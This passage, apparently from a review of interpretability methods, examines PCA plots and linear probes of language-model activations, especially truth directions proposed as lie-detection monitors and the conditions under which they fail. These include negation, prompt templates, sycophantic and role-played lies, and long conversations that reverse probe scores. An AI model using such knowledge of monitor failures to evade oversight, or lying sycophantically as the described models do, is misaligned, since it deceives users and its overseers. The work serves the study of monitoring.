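The last term adds a second component shaped like the slope of the signal, which goes up and then down. The next term of the expansion adds a third, shaped like the signal's curvature. In recordings from a working-memory task, the second and third components related to the decision looked like these two derivatives, and the paper describes them as likely artifacts. Something similar could happen with text if a researcher compares prompts position by position and the decisive word comes a token or two earlier in some prompts than in others.

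Smoothness doesn't explain every pattern. *From Neurons to Neutrons* studied a network trained on data about atomic nuclei, and plotted the vectors the network had learned for each number of protons. The first two components separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness would put the slowest waves first, but switching between even and odd is the fastest alternation possible among whole numbers, so this split is much better evidence of learned structure than an arc would be.

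### The grid in the in-context graph task

The best-studied dispute over such a plot began with *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025). They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a 4×4 grid and generated a list of words by a random walk, moving to a neighbouring word at each step. They gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B, which had to predict a valid next word. They then averaged each word's activations over its recent occurrences and ran PCA on the 16 averages. Once the model had processed enough of the list, the plot for layer 26 showed the words in their places on the grid. The plot also showed a ring when they arranged the words in a ring instead.

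Park and colleagues measured the fit using the Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the averages of neighbouring words. They also proved that if the averages minimise this energy without collapsing to a single point, the first two components are the two smoothest patterns on the graph, which mathematicians often use to draw graphs. The observed components matched these patterns closely, with cosines of about 0.95 for the grid. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model reorganises its activations to mirror the graph and that this allows it to do the task.

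Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposed something simpler. An attention head is a part of the model that moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each position. Induction heads then find earlier occurrences of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If "bird" once followed "apple", the model predicts "bird" after the next "apple". In a random walk that prediction is always valid, so the model needs no map. (Park and colleagues had rejected copying because accuracy rose more slowly than perfect recall would allow, but that doesn't exclude imperfect recall.)

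The grid in the plot could then be a by-product of the previous-token heads. The word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours, so the average activation for "apple" contains a little of each neighbour. Arditi tested this without a language model by giving each of the 16 words a random vector with 4,096 coordinates. PCA of these vectors showed no order. After Arditi added the average of the neighbours' vectors to each word's vector a single time, PCA showed a clear grid.

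This is the smoothness effect again, on a graph instead of a line. It is easiest to calculate for a ring of 16 words. Mixing each vector with its two neighbours multiplies the variance of a wave around the ring by (1 + cos θ)², where θ is the wave's change of phase from one word to the next. This factor is 3.7 for the slowest waves, which go around the ring once (θ = 22.5°), and zero for the fastest, which alternates from word to word. Before mixing, all the waves have about the same variance, and the first two principal components explain about 13% of the total. After mixing, the first two explain 37%, and the plot is a circle because they are a sine and a cosine.

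Arditi also switched off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024. Accuracy here is the total probability the model assigns to valid next words.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

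The third row is the most informative. Accuracy more than halved while the grid remained, so the grid is not sufficient for good predictions. The last row cannot show that the grid is necessary, because switching off these heads damages both the grid and the copying mechanism.

The toy model shows that a grid in a plot of averages is not evidence of a global map, but it doesn't prove that the grid in Llama arises the same way. Arditi notes that real attention heads transform what they copy, and that they work from the first tokens onwards, while the grid becomes clear only late in the sequence.

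Park and colleagues had run their own causal test, in which they changed only the first two PCA coordinates of the last word's activation to match those of another word on the graph. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a valid neighbour of the other word in 57% of cases, compared with 16% for a random change. Changing three components raised this to 68%. So the components in the plot do affect predictions, and "by-product" is too strong if it means that nothing later in the model depends on them. But the test doesn't show whether the model is using a map or copying. If later layers treat the altered activation as the other word, induction heads will look up what followed that word and predict the same neighbours.

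Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argued that the graph plays a larger role. They alternated stretches of walks on a grid and a ring made from the same 16 words. With equal amounts of each, they found both graphs in the PCA plots and described them as lying in orthogonal subspaces, whereas they would expect pure copying to produce a single blend. This is weak evidence, because PCA makes its components orthogonal for any data, and they left measuring the angles between the subspaces and the graphs' own smooth patterns as a next step. In their test with a ring, the normalised energy went from 0.785 to 0.828 (with an uncertainty of 0.076) as the context grew. Lower values mean a better fit, so this change does not support the improvement they saw in the plot.

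Their interventions are more informative. They paired 200 grid contexts with ring contexts that ended in the same word, and copied the final activation from the grid run into the ring run. This moved the predictions 60% of the way to the grid's neighbours at layer 16, 86% at layer 26 and 99% at layer 30. The model has 32 layers, so its prediction is almost complete by layer 30, and we would expect a figure near 100% there under any theory.

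The copied activation also made the model favour grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring context. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does more than replay the transitions it has read. However, the activation came from a 1,400-word grid context. The grid has 24 edges, so the walk would have crossed each about 58 times, and copying within that context could explain the result.

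Kowalyshyn and colleagues obtained better evidence by steering. They subtracted the mean activation in ring contexts from the mean in grid contexts, then added the difference to the activations in new ring contexts. At the highest strength, this moved predictions 45% of the way to the grid, compared with 2% for a random vector of the same length and about zero for a direction computed from shuffled labels. The activations therefore contain usable information about which graph the words come from. The same vector had much less effect on predictions of particular neighbours that the context had never shown, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model uses copying and a representation of the graph in parallel.

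The steering result is evidence that the model represents which graph is present, but a direction that distinguishes a grid from a ring contains much less information than a map of 16 places. To distinguish a map from copying, researchers would need a walk that never crosses one particular edge, because only a model with a map might still predict the missing neighbour. Arditi cites concurrent work by Lepori and colleagues, who found that models encode the graph but have difficulty using it for later spatial reasoning.

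### A curve with causal support

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) also began with PCA of averages, but they then established what the model does with the pattern. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which requires it to track the number of characters in the current line. They averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components explained 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix when plotted on the first three components.

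A smooth, ordered series would produce a curve whether or not the model used it to count, so the shape of the plot alone could not show that the model does. The paper makes a related point about the ripples in the curve. Its toy example has 150 vectors arranged in a circle, each similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to those further away. Keeping only the top five principal components makes the circle ripple.

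The evidence for that comes from two interventions. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues removed the top components from the activations at one early layer and, for comparison, removed a random subspace of the same size. Removing the top components had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the second, they used a prompt with a limit of 50 characters per line, 42 characters already on the current line, and a next word that needed ten characters. Within the six-dimensional subspace, they replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for other counts, which was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

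They also found attention heads that use the curve. One type of head compares the current count with the width of the previous line by rotating one curve until it lines up with the other at a small offset. The best-matching vectors from the two curves had a cosine of about 0.25 before this transformation and close to 1 after it. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such alignment. The comparison needs more than one dimension because a model can rotate a curve but can only stretch or shift values along a straight line.

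A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but it would not have revealed any of this. Its accuracy might suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line.

Removing a PCA subspace is not always a clean test. The paper points out that other features may share the same dimensions, so the damage could come from losing them instead. This was less of a concern here because the model uses the count subspace on most tokens, but the damage was largely confined to line breaks.

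### Structure missing from the first two components

A plot of the first two principal components can miss structure that appears in the next two. In another experiment, Park and colleagues arranged the seven days of the week in a ring in scrambled order. PC1 and PC2 still showed the usual order of the days, while the new ring appeared in PC3 and PC4. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order. A plot of only PC1 and PC2 would therefore have wrongly suggested that the model had not learned it.

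Looking at a few more components doesn't always help. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, represents the choice between short-term and long-term options. It used two datasets of 500 pairs each. The explicit dataset used words about time, and the implicit one conveyed the time frame only through meaning.

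In the implicit dataset, where the wording did not reveal whether an option was short-term or long-term, the first two components showed no separation between the two kinds of option, and PC1 explained only 2% to 5% of the variance, depending on the layer. Yet a linear probe reached 99.2% accuracy at layer 26 on pairs it had not trained on. In the explicit dataset, the two kinds formed clear clusters, and PC1 explained 9.5% of the variance at the first layer, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the clusters to differences in vocabulary.

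A direction can separate two classes accurately while accounting for little of the variance, because accuracy depends on the distance between the classes relative to their spread along that direction, while PCA ranks directions by total variance. Suppose activations have 2,500 dimensions and a total variance of about 2,500, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 along the direction that separates them. For 99.2% accuracy, the class means must be about 4.8 units apart. If the classes are equal in size, this separation adds 4.8²/4 = 5.8 to the variance along that direction, bringing it to 6.8, which is less than 0.3% of the total. A PC1 with 3% of the total would have a variance of 75. Differences in topic, length and phrasing could easily account for dozens of components with more variance than the separating direction, and that direction might not coincide with any single component.

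Such a probe needs controls, because with thousands of dimensions it can find a boundary for almost any labels in its training data. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, accuracy on new pairs stayed near 50%. This rules out an error in the procedure but not vocabulary as the explanation, since shuffling also breaks any link between words and labels. With the real labels, accuracy was already about 80% at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so some of the signal probably comes from individual words. In a more convincing test, they applied the probe trained on the implicit dataset to the explicit one without retraining. Accuracy stayed above 95%, although the vocabulary was different.

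A probe's accuracy does not show whether the model uses the direction the probe finds. Steering with a vector derived from the probes shifted the model's choices most at layers 19 to 22 and only weakly at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate. At layer 22, steering made long-term answers about 3.4 times as likely relative to short-term ones. Changing a property therefore does not necessarily have the most effect at the layer where it is easiest to read.

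Lee's study of paradoxes is a weaker example. The PCA plots showed no separate clusters for the four kinds of statement, but a probe distinguished coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (0.5 is chance). Classifiers that used only word patterns or prompt length scored at most 0.54. Lee kept all versions of the same puzzle together when splitting the data, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a puzzle from training. However, every coherent statement was a control Lee had written for a puzzle, so the probe may have detected some other difference between controls and puzzles.

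In the study by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the same kind of signal is invisible in one PCA plot and obvious in another. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets, one after another, each containing facts about different famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases. They then asked the model about the aliases and recorded its activations. Probes could tell people in the first dataset from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people the probes had not trained on, so the activations contained information about when the model had learned about each person.

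In a simpler version with two datasets, PC1 and PC2 each explained less than 7% of the variance, and the two sets of activations overlapped completely. But when Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged the activations for each of the six datasets and applied PCA to the six averages, the averages lay along a slightly curved line in the order of training. PC1 explained 72% of the variance among the averages and PC2 10.4%, but those two components together explained only 1.13% of the variance of the individual activations. As with the persona maps, averaging leaves almost nothing but the between-group covariance, even if it was small to begin with. The plots of words on a grid and of character counts are clear for the same reason.

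The plot of six averages is weak evidence on its own. If each round of training had moved the averages by a random step, PCA would also put them in order along a shallow arc, with about 64% of the variance on PC1 and 17% on PC2. Two other results in the paper are harder to explain as a random walk. The direction from the fifth average to the sixth put the earlier averages in the right order, whereas in a random walk the last step would be independent of the earlier steps. The training-order lines were also roughly parallel across four separate training runs with different aliases.

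Vector length doesn't explain the signal either. Late activations were longer at some token positions, but probes still reached about 70% accuracy at one position where the average lengths were the same. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also selected subsets of the two-dataset version in which six statistics, including length, had nearly the same joint distribution for early and late data. At most token positions, probes did about as well on these subsets as on random subsets of the same size.

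The model can be trained to use the signal. After further training to identify which stage an alias came from, it answered correctly for 79.8% of aliases not included in that training, compared with 50% for guessing. The study doesn't establish that the model uses this information ordinarily.

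## Do language models have one truth direction or many?

A truth direction is a direction in a model's activations along which true statements score higher than false ones. If one direction worked for every kind of statement, a monitor could use it to flag answers that the model represents as false. Some researchers have reported a universal truth direction and others many unrelated ones, sometimes with the same datasets. Much of the disagreement comes from which statements they combined before computing the direction.

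### Plots of one dataset at a time

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and grouped them into datasets that each had a fixed template and topic. They made further datasets by inserting "not". They ran the statements through three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and recorded activations at the full stop ending each statement. They subtracted each dataset's mean before running PCA.

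In the two larger models, true and false statements separated clearly on PC1 and PC2 within each of these sets. The template and topic hardly varied within a set, so there was little besides truth for the first components to capture. When Marks and Tegmark took activations at the last word instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, for example putting true and false statements ending in "China" together. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) later found a clean split between true and false statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B, but not in two collections of more varied claims.

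The axis that separated true from false statements was not the same for every dataset, though PC1 of the city statements also separated them in several other datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the axes for the city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, roughly perpendicular in the middle (at layer 12) and aligned in later layers. In the same model, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions, so the true statements of one set lay on the same side as the false statements of the other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both sets separated in the same direction.

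Marks and Tegmark suggested that each axis mixes two features. One correlates with truth in both datasets, and the other correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. "Close association" would be an example of the second, because "France" is closely associated with "Paris" whether or not the sentence contains "not". The probability that the model assigns to a text follows the same pattern. In the 70-billion-parameter model, its correlation with truth was +0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negations. PC1 computed from the city statements alone could therefore reflect truth, association or probability.

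### A general direction and one that depends on polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, turned this idea into a model with two directions. A statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated. As Long and colleagues write the model, the activation of a statement from dataset i is approximately

x = μᵢ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μᵢ is the dataset's mean, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is a second truth direction whose sign depends on polarity.

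| Statement | τ | p | Difference from the dataset's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

The two statements with a positive t_P are the ones that mention France, so t_P represents whether the claim would be true without the "not". Polarity itself affects only the dataset means μᵢ in this model.

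For affirmative statements alone, the mean activation of true statements minus that of false ones is 2(t_G + t_P). No analysis of these statements can separate t_G from t_P, because the two vectors have equal coefficients for every statement. For negated statements alone, the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). If a researcher combines equal numbers of true affirmative, false affirmative, true negated and false negated statements, t_P cancels and the difference is 2t_G.

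How much of t_P cancels depends on the mix of affirmative and negated statements. If a share q of both the true and the false statements is affirmative, the difference of means is 2t_G + 2(2q − 1)t_P, so a set that is 80% affirmative keeps 60% of t_P. If the true statements are mostly affirmative and the false ones mostly negated, the direction also reflects whether a statement contains the word "not", just as the politeness axis in the earlier example also reflected language.

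The model also accounts for the three arrangements that Marks and Tegmark saw. Suppose that t_G and t_P are perpendicular, with lengths g and h. The cosine between the affirmative and the negated axis is then

(g² − h²) / (g² + h²)

This is close to −1 when t_P is much longer, zero when the lengths are equal, and close to +1 when t_G is much longer. For comparisons of numbers, "larger" and "smaller" replace affirmative and negated, and t_P represents whether the first number is larger.

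With equal numbers of each kind, merging the datasets cancels t_P in the difference of means but not in PCA, which doesn't use labels. If each dataset's mean is also subtracted, the truth-related part of the covariance is t_G t_Gᵀ + t_P t_Pᵀ, so PCA puts the longer vector first. If the dataset means are not subtracted, the difference between affirmative and negated statements adds a third direction, which may come before both.

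Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. They built a classifier on t_G and tested it on scenarios in which the model itself lied. It was right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

### Testing affirmative and negated facts

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested the model directly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, using all four versions of each fact. Vicidomini chose the layer using only affirmative statements and computed the scores on facts left out of the fit.

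| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine between the affirmative and negated axes | −0.415 |
| AUROC of the affirmative axis on affirmative facts | 0.981 |
| AUROC of the affirmative axis on negated facts | 0.079 |
| AUROC of the general direction on negated facts | 0.954 |

The axis found from affirmative statements also separates true negated statements from false ones well, but in reverse order, with the false ones ranked higher.

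If the affirmative and negated axes are equally long, then t_G and t_P are perpendicular, and a cosine of −0.415 implies that t_P is about 1.56 times as long as t_G. The difference of means would then rank negated statements in the wrong order whenever more than about 71% of the training statements were affirmative, so including only a few negated examples would not prevent the error.

The same ratio predicts what happens without labels. Vicidomini merged pairs of both polarities, subtracted the false version from the true one in each pair, and found the main direction of these differences with a singular value decomposition, which here amounts to PCA without centring. The leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. With t_P 1.56 times as long, the variance along it would be 2.4 times as large, so it should come first. Merging both polarities therefore recovered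 the general direction only when the labels said which statements were true. (Unsupervised methods that find something other than truth come up again under the choice of contrast sets.)

The AUROC of 0.954 is weaker evidence for a general truth feature than it may appear. t_G and t_P can reproduce any pair of affirmative and negated axes, because any two vectors have a sum and a difference. The axes are about 115 degrees apart, and the direction halfway between them keeps 54% of the separation along each. It would keep that much even if the model used two unrelated mechanisms to judge affirmative and negated statements.

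Testing probes on kinds of statement they weren't trained on gives better evidence. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, and the probes were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations. Number comparisons and translations share little vocabulary, so the probes must detect something broader than the comparison of numbers.

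Their steering results were less consistent. They shifted activations along each direction and measured how far this moved the model from calling a false translation false to calling it true. A score of 1 meant the model became as confident as it was about real translations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding negations to the city statements raised the score for the difference-of-means direction from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, although the merged data gave more accurate probes. Marks and Tegmark called this surprising. It may have happened because the size of the shift depended on the distance between the true and false means. The "larger than" and "smaller than" sets separated in opposite directions in this model, so merging them would have cancelled most of that distance and made the shift small.

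### Recovering truth and polarity together

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) found all the directions at once, without labelling which statements were true, for statements about cities at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. Each city appeared in four statements, with the right or the wrong country and with or without "not".

The method adds up the activations of the four versions for each city. Whatever the versions have in common, such as the city, accumulates in the sum. Truth, polarity and the choice of country each take one value in two versions and the opposite value in the other two, so they cancel. Schouten and Bloem therefore look for directions along which the sums vary much less than the individual activations do. To find them, they subtract one covariance matrix from the other and take the eigenvectors of the result.

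The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether the claim was true with any "not" removed, as t_P does, and the third separated affirmative from negated statements. The equation above has only two directions because it includes this last difference, polarity, in the dataset means.

Schouten and Bloem describe the three directions as orthogonal, but the method, like PCA, produces orthogonal directions for any data. The order of the directions is more informative, because the method gives roughly the largest of the cancelling directions first. General truth was therefore larger than t_P at this layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, general truth was the smaller of the two, so a researcher cannot assume that the first direction means the same thing in two models.

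These experiments find directions in activations but don't test whether the model uses them to handle negation. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) intervened on the activations while models judged whether one sentence followed from another. It found one subspace for whether the two sentences describe the same event and another for whether their polarities agree. Changing both subspaces together redirected the model's answer more reliably than changing only one. The polarity subspace also worked for other ways of expressing negation, but it was not reliably interchangeable between matching and non-matching events. The study covered simple English sentences and left out quantified negation such as "No one visited".

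### From polarity to kinds of truth

Statements differ by task as well as by negation. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained probes on more than 40 merged datasets (*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*). These probes transferred well to other tasks, whereas the accuracy of probes trained on a single dataset fell by about 25 percentage points on other datasets. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues compared probes trained on separate tasks and found that their directions were nearly perpendicular (*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, 2025). The two results are compatible, because a probe trained on merged data can find a direction that works across tasks even when probes trained on separate tasks find different ones.

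Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried both approaches on the same data. They proposed that a model has many truth directions, ranging from some that work in all domains to others that work in only one. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and two kinds of lie. In the sycophantic set, the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the "expectation-inverted" set, a prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counted as the lie.

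Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. Probes trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. The labels partly explain this low score. A probe that learned only literal truth from those lies would have its sign reversed and score near 0, so 0.28 suggests a mixture of literal truth and something else. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each domain as a probe trained on that domain alone.

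Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. But a probe can also succeed on merged data by adding up unrelated directions. Suppose a model had seven perpendicular truth directions, one for each domain, with true and false statements 8 standard deviations apart along each. The average of the seven directions would still separate true from false statements by 8/√7 ≈ 3.0 standard deviations in every domain, for an AUROC of about 0.98.

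Another of their experiments rules out the simplest version of this alternative. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this until they had five perpendicular directions that all worked across domains. If each domain had only one direction, a second such probe would be impossible, because each probe would need a positive weight on all seven directions, and two vectors with only positive weights cannot be perpendicular. However, after removing the shared directions, they still found several directions that worked in one domain and scored near chance elsewhere. If each domain has several directions of its own, sums of them could again look like general directions. The transfer among the five kinds of truth is harder to explain this way, because each of those probes was trained on only one kind.

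The study also casts doubt on using angles to count truth directions. The ordinary cosine between two probes predicted only 56% of the variation in how well they transferred, while a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data predicted 98%. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test inputs, so this result is not very surprising. The ordinary cosine can mislead because the activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100, and two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions while ranking every statement alike. Nearly perpendicular directions, as in the study by Azizian and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence that a model has separate notions of truth.

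Steering gave different results from probing. Ying and colleagues shifted activations in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the difference in log probability between the correct answer to a factual question and a wrong one. Most domain-specific directions increased this difference slightly, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that only the specific directions affect the output. The choice of data matters here too, because the general direction had to fit sycophantic lies as well as facts. The sycophancy direction reduced the difference even more on these factual questions.

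The separation between factual truth and sycophancy comes partly from chat training. Probes trained on factual and other non-ethical truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models without chat training. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59.

### Layers, tasks and prompt templates

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B for each of its nine tasks. Probes for simple city statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. The same probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated city statements from layer 4 to layer 10, and worked on them only from the middle layers on. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. In later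 layers, t_G accounted for more of the variance than t_P, whose share shrank.

The paper concludes that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property. The formula above predicts that the affirmative and negated axes will be opposite in early layers, perpendicular where the two parts are equal, and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. The choice of layer can therefore determine whether a researcher reports one truth direction or two, even with the same statements.

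The tasks in *Testing the Limits* ranged from single facts to counting how many cities on a list are in a given country, and to arithmetic with one, two or three operations. Probes trained on single facts transferred to negations and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but not to counting over five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The harder tasks also had longer prompts, and the paper notes that it cannot rule out length as a cause. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had likewise found strong transfer across logical transformations of a statement and weaker transfer to question answering.

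The wording around a statement also changed the truth direction. The paper compared the bare statement "The city of Paris is in France." with a template that first asks "Is the following correct?" and ends in "Answer:". For facts, negations and conjunctions, probes trained on the two versions were almost perpendicular in many layers. The transfer test is more convincing, given the problem with cosines, and it showed that probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy at certain layers when the question came first. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference in the layers where truth directions emerge, so the colon was not the cause.

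Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so whether the prompt asked for a judgement mattered more than how it asked. Asking also improved transfer between some tasks. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to simple facts when the prompts were bare statements, but reached a mean AUROC of 0.96 when they asked for a judgement. A study that used only bare statements would therefore have found a larger difference between truth in arithmetic and truth in geography than a study that always asked for a judgement.

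An instruction can also make the labels differ from the truth of the statements. When Long and colleagues told models to assess statements incorrectly, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%. Their probes, trained to predict the answer the model had been told to give, still worked well. Under this instruction, the directions for "the model will answer True" and "the statement is true" are opposite, while under a neutral prompt they are hard to tell apart.

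### Directions that flip during a conversation

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that the scores of the same questions changed sign as a conversation went on.

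In one experiment, researchers asked Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions and recorded its activations as it processed each possible answer. They trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers, then subtracted its score for the non-factual answer from its score for the factual one. A negative difference means the probe scored the non-factual answer higher.

In the first test, a short prompt declared an "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers. The difference became negative even for basic science questions. The probe might have learned which answer the model should give rather than which answer is factual, since the two normally coincide. Lampinen and colleagues therefore merged ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions to fit the next probe. Like merging affirmative and negated statements, this cancels whatever changes sign between the two contexts and keeps the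 rest.

The new probe still failed in two other scripted conversations, one in which the model comes to describe itself as conscious and one in which it talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe kept ranking factual answers higher on general science questions, but the ranking reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The model's answers changed in a similar way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

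A conversation held with Gemma itself had a similar effect, so the cause was not simply that another model had written the script. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the ranking switched back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. Stories on similar themes had much less effect, and so did replaying the conversations to the 4-billion-parameter version of the model. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play rather than a change in what the model believes. They also note that the experiment does not show that these representations cause the model's answers, because the activations come from after the answer.

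Adding opposite-day prompts to the training data made the probe robust to opposite-day prompts. But the training data contained nothing like the conversations, in which the direction had a new relationship to the facts. The conversation about chakras is the stronger case because its "correct" label is more certain than the one in the discussion of consciousness.

### Where the studies disagree

| Study | Merged to fit a direction | Kept apart or varied |
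|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | a dataset and its opposite, in some probes | topic, sentence form, model size |
| Bürger and colleagues | affirmative and negated statements on several topics | one layer at a time |
| Ying and colleagues | five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie, in the joint probe | each domain, in the transfer tests |
| *Testing the Limits* | nothing across tasks or templates | nine tasks, several templates, every layer |
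| Lampinen and colleagues | ordinary and opposite-day questions | stages of a conversation, topic of the question |

Most of the findings in the table are compatible. Ying and colleagues show that one probe can work across many domains if it is trained on all of them, and *Testing the Limits* shows that probes trained on one task often fail on another. The second paper did not train a probe on all nine tasks together, so it leaves open whether a single direction would work for counting, arithmetic and geography. Its results suggest that such a probe would do poorly on the hardest tasks, because even probes trained specifically on those tasks did poorly.

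They do disagree about what would count as a general truth direction. Ying and colleagues count a direction as general if it separates true from false statements in every domain they tested. They define truth directions by what the activations encode, and don't require them to affect the model's behaviour. The evidence for generality is good by that standard. A stricter standard would require the model to compute one quantity and use it for many kinds of statement, and the steering results are evidence that the direction Ying and colleagues found doesn't meet it.

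Bürger and colleagues present their two-dimensional structure as universal across models, while *Testing the Limits* finds it only at a transitional depth. Both can be right about the layers they measured. For a lie detector, this means t_P is a greater danger in early layers than in late ones.

The conversational flips raise a harder problem than the other two disputes, because no one can list every kind of context a model might be given. Training on a wider mixture helps with every group in the mixture. To find out whether the resulting direction tracks truth in general, researchers would have to leave out whole groups, such as all sycophantic lies or all role-play, fit the direction on the rest, and check whether it ranks the statements in the omitted groups correctly. Transfer among the five kinds of truth passes a test of this sort, but transfer to sycophancy and to questions about the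 current conversation does not.

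## Do maps of emotions and personas describe the model or the list of items?

Studies of truth usually plot a point for each statement, but studies of emotions and personas more often average the activations over many texts, so that each point stands for an emotion such as "afraid" or a role such as "bard". The researchers choose the list of emotions or roles, and a language model usually writes the texts. Some features of the map come from the list, some from the texts and some from the model under study.

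### PCA on averages

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a map of 171 emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the five-step procedure on the base version of Google's open model Gemma 2 27B and showed the new figures beside the original ones.

1. Write stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for every combination of the 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 in total. The stories convey the emotion without naming it.
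2. Average the activations. Hollowell used layer 31 of 46, averaged over the tokens of each story from the 50th onwards, and then averaged over the 1,200 stories for each emotion.
3. Subtract the grand mean, which is the mean of the 171 averages.
4. Remove directions that have little to do with emotion. These are the top principal components of 500 emotionally neutral dialogues, enough of them to explain half of the variance in the dialogues.
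5. Run PCA on the 171 vectors.

Every emotion appears with the same 100 topics, so differences between topics largely cancel out in the averages, but nothing balances the list of emotions in this way.

Like any set of group means, the averages for k items span at most k − 1 dimensions. If the k points are all equally far from each other, the variance is the same in every direction they span, so each of the k − 1 components explains 1/(k − 1) of it. Unrelated vectors of equal length are nearly equidistant in thousands of dimensions, because they are nearly at right angles to each other. So if the items had nothing in common, each component would explain roughly 1/(k − 1) of the variance.

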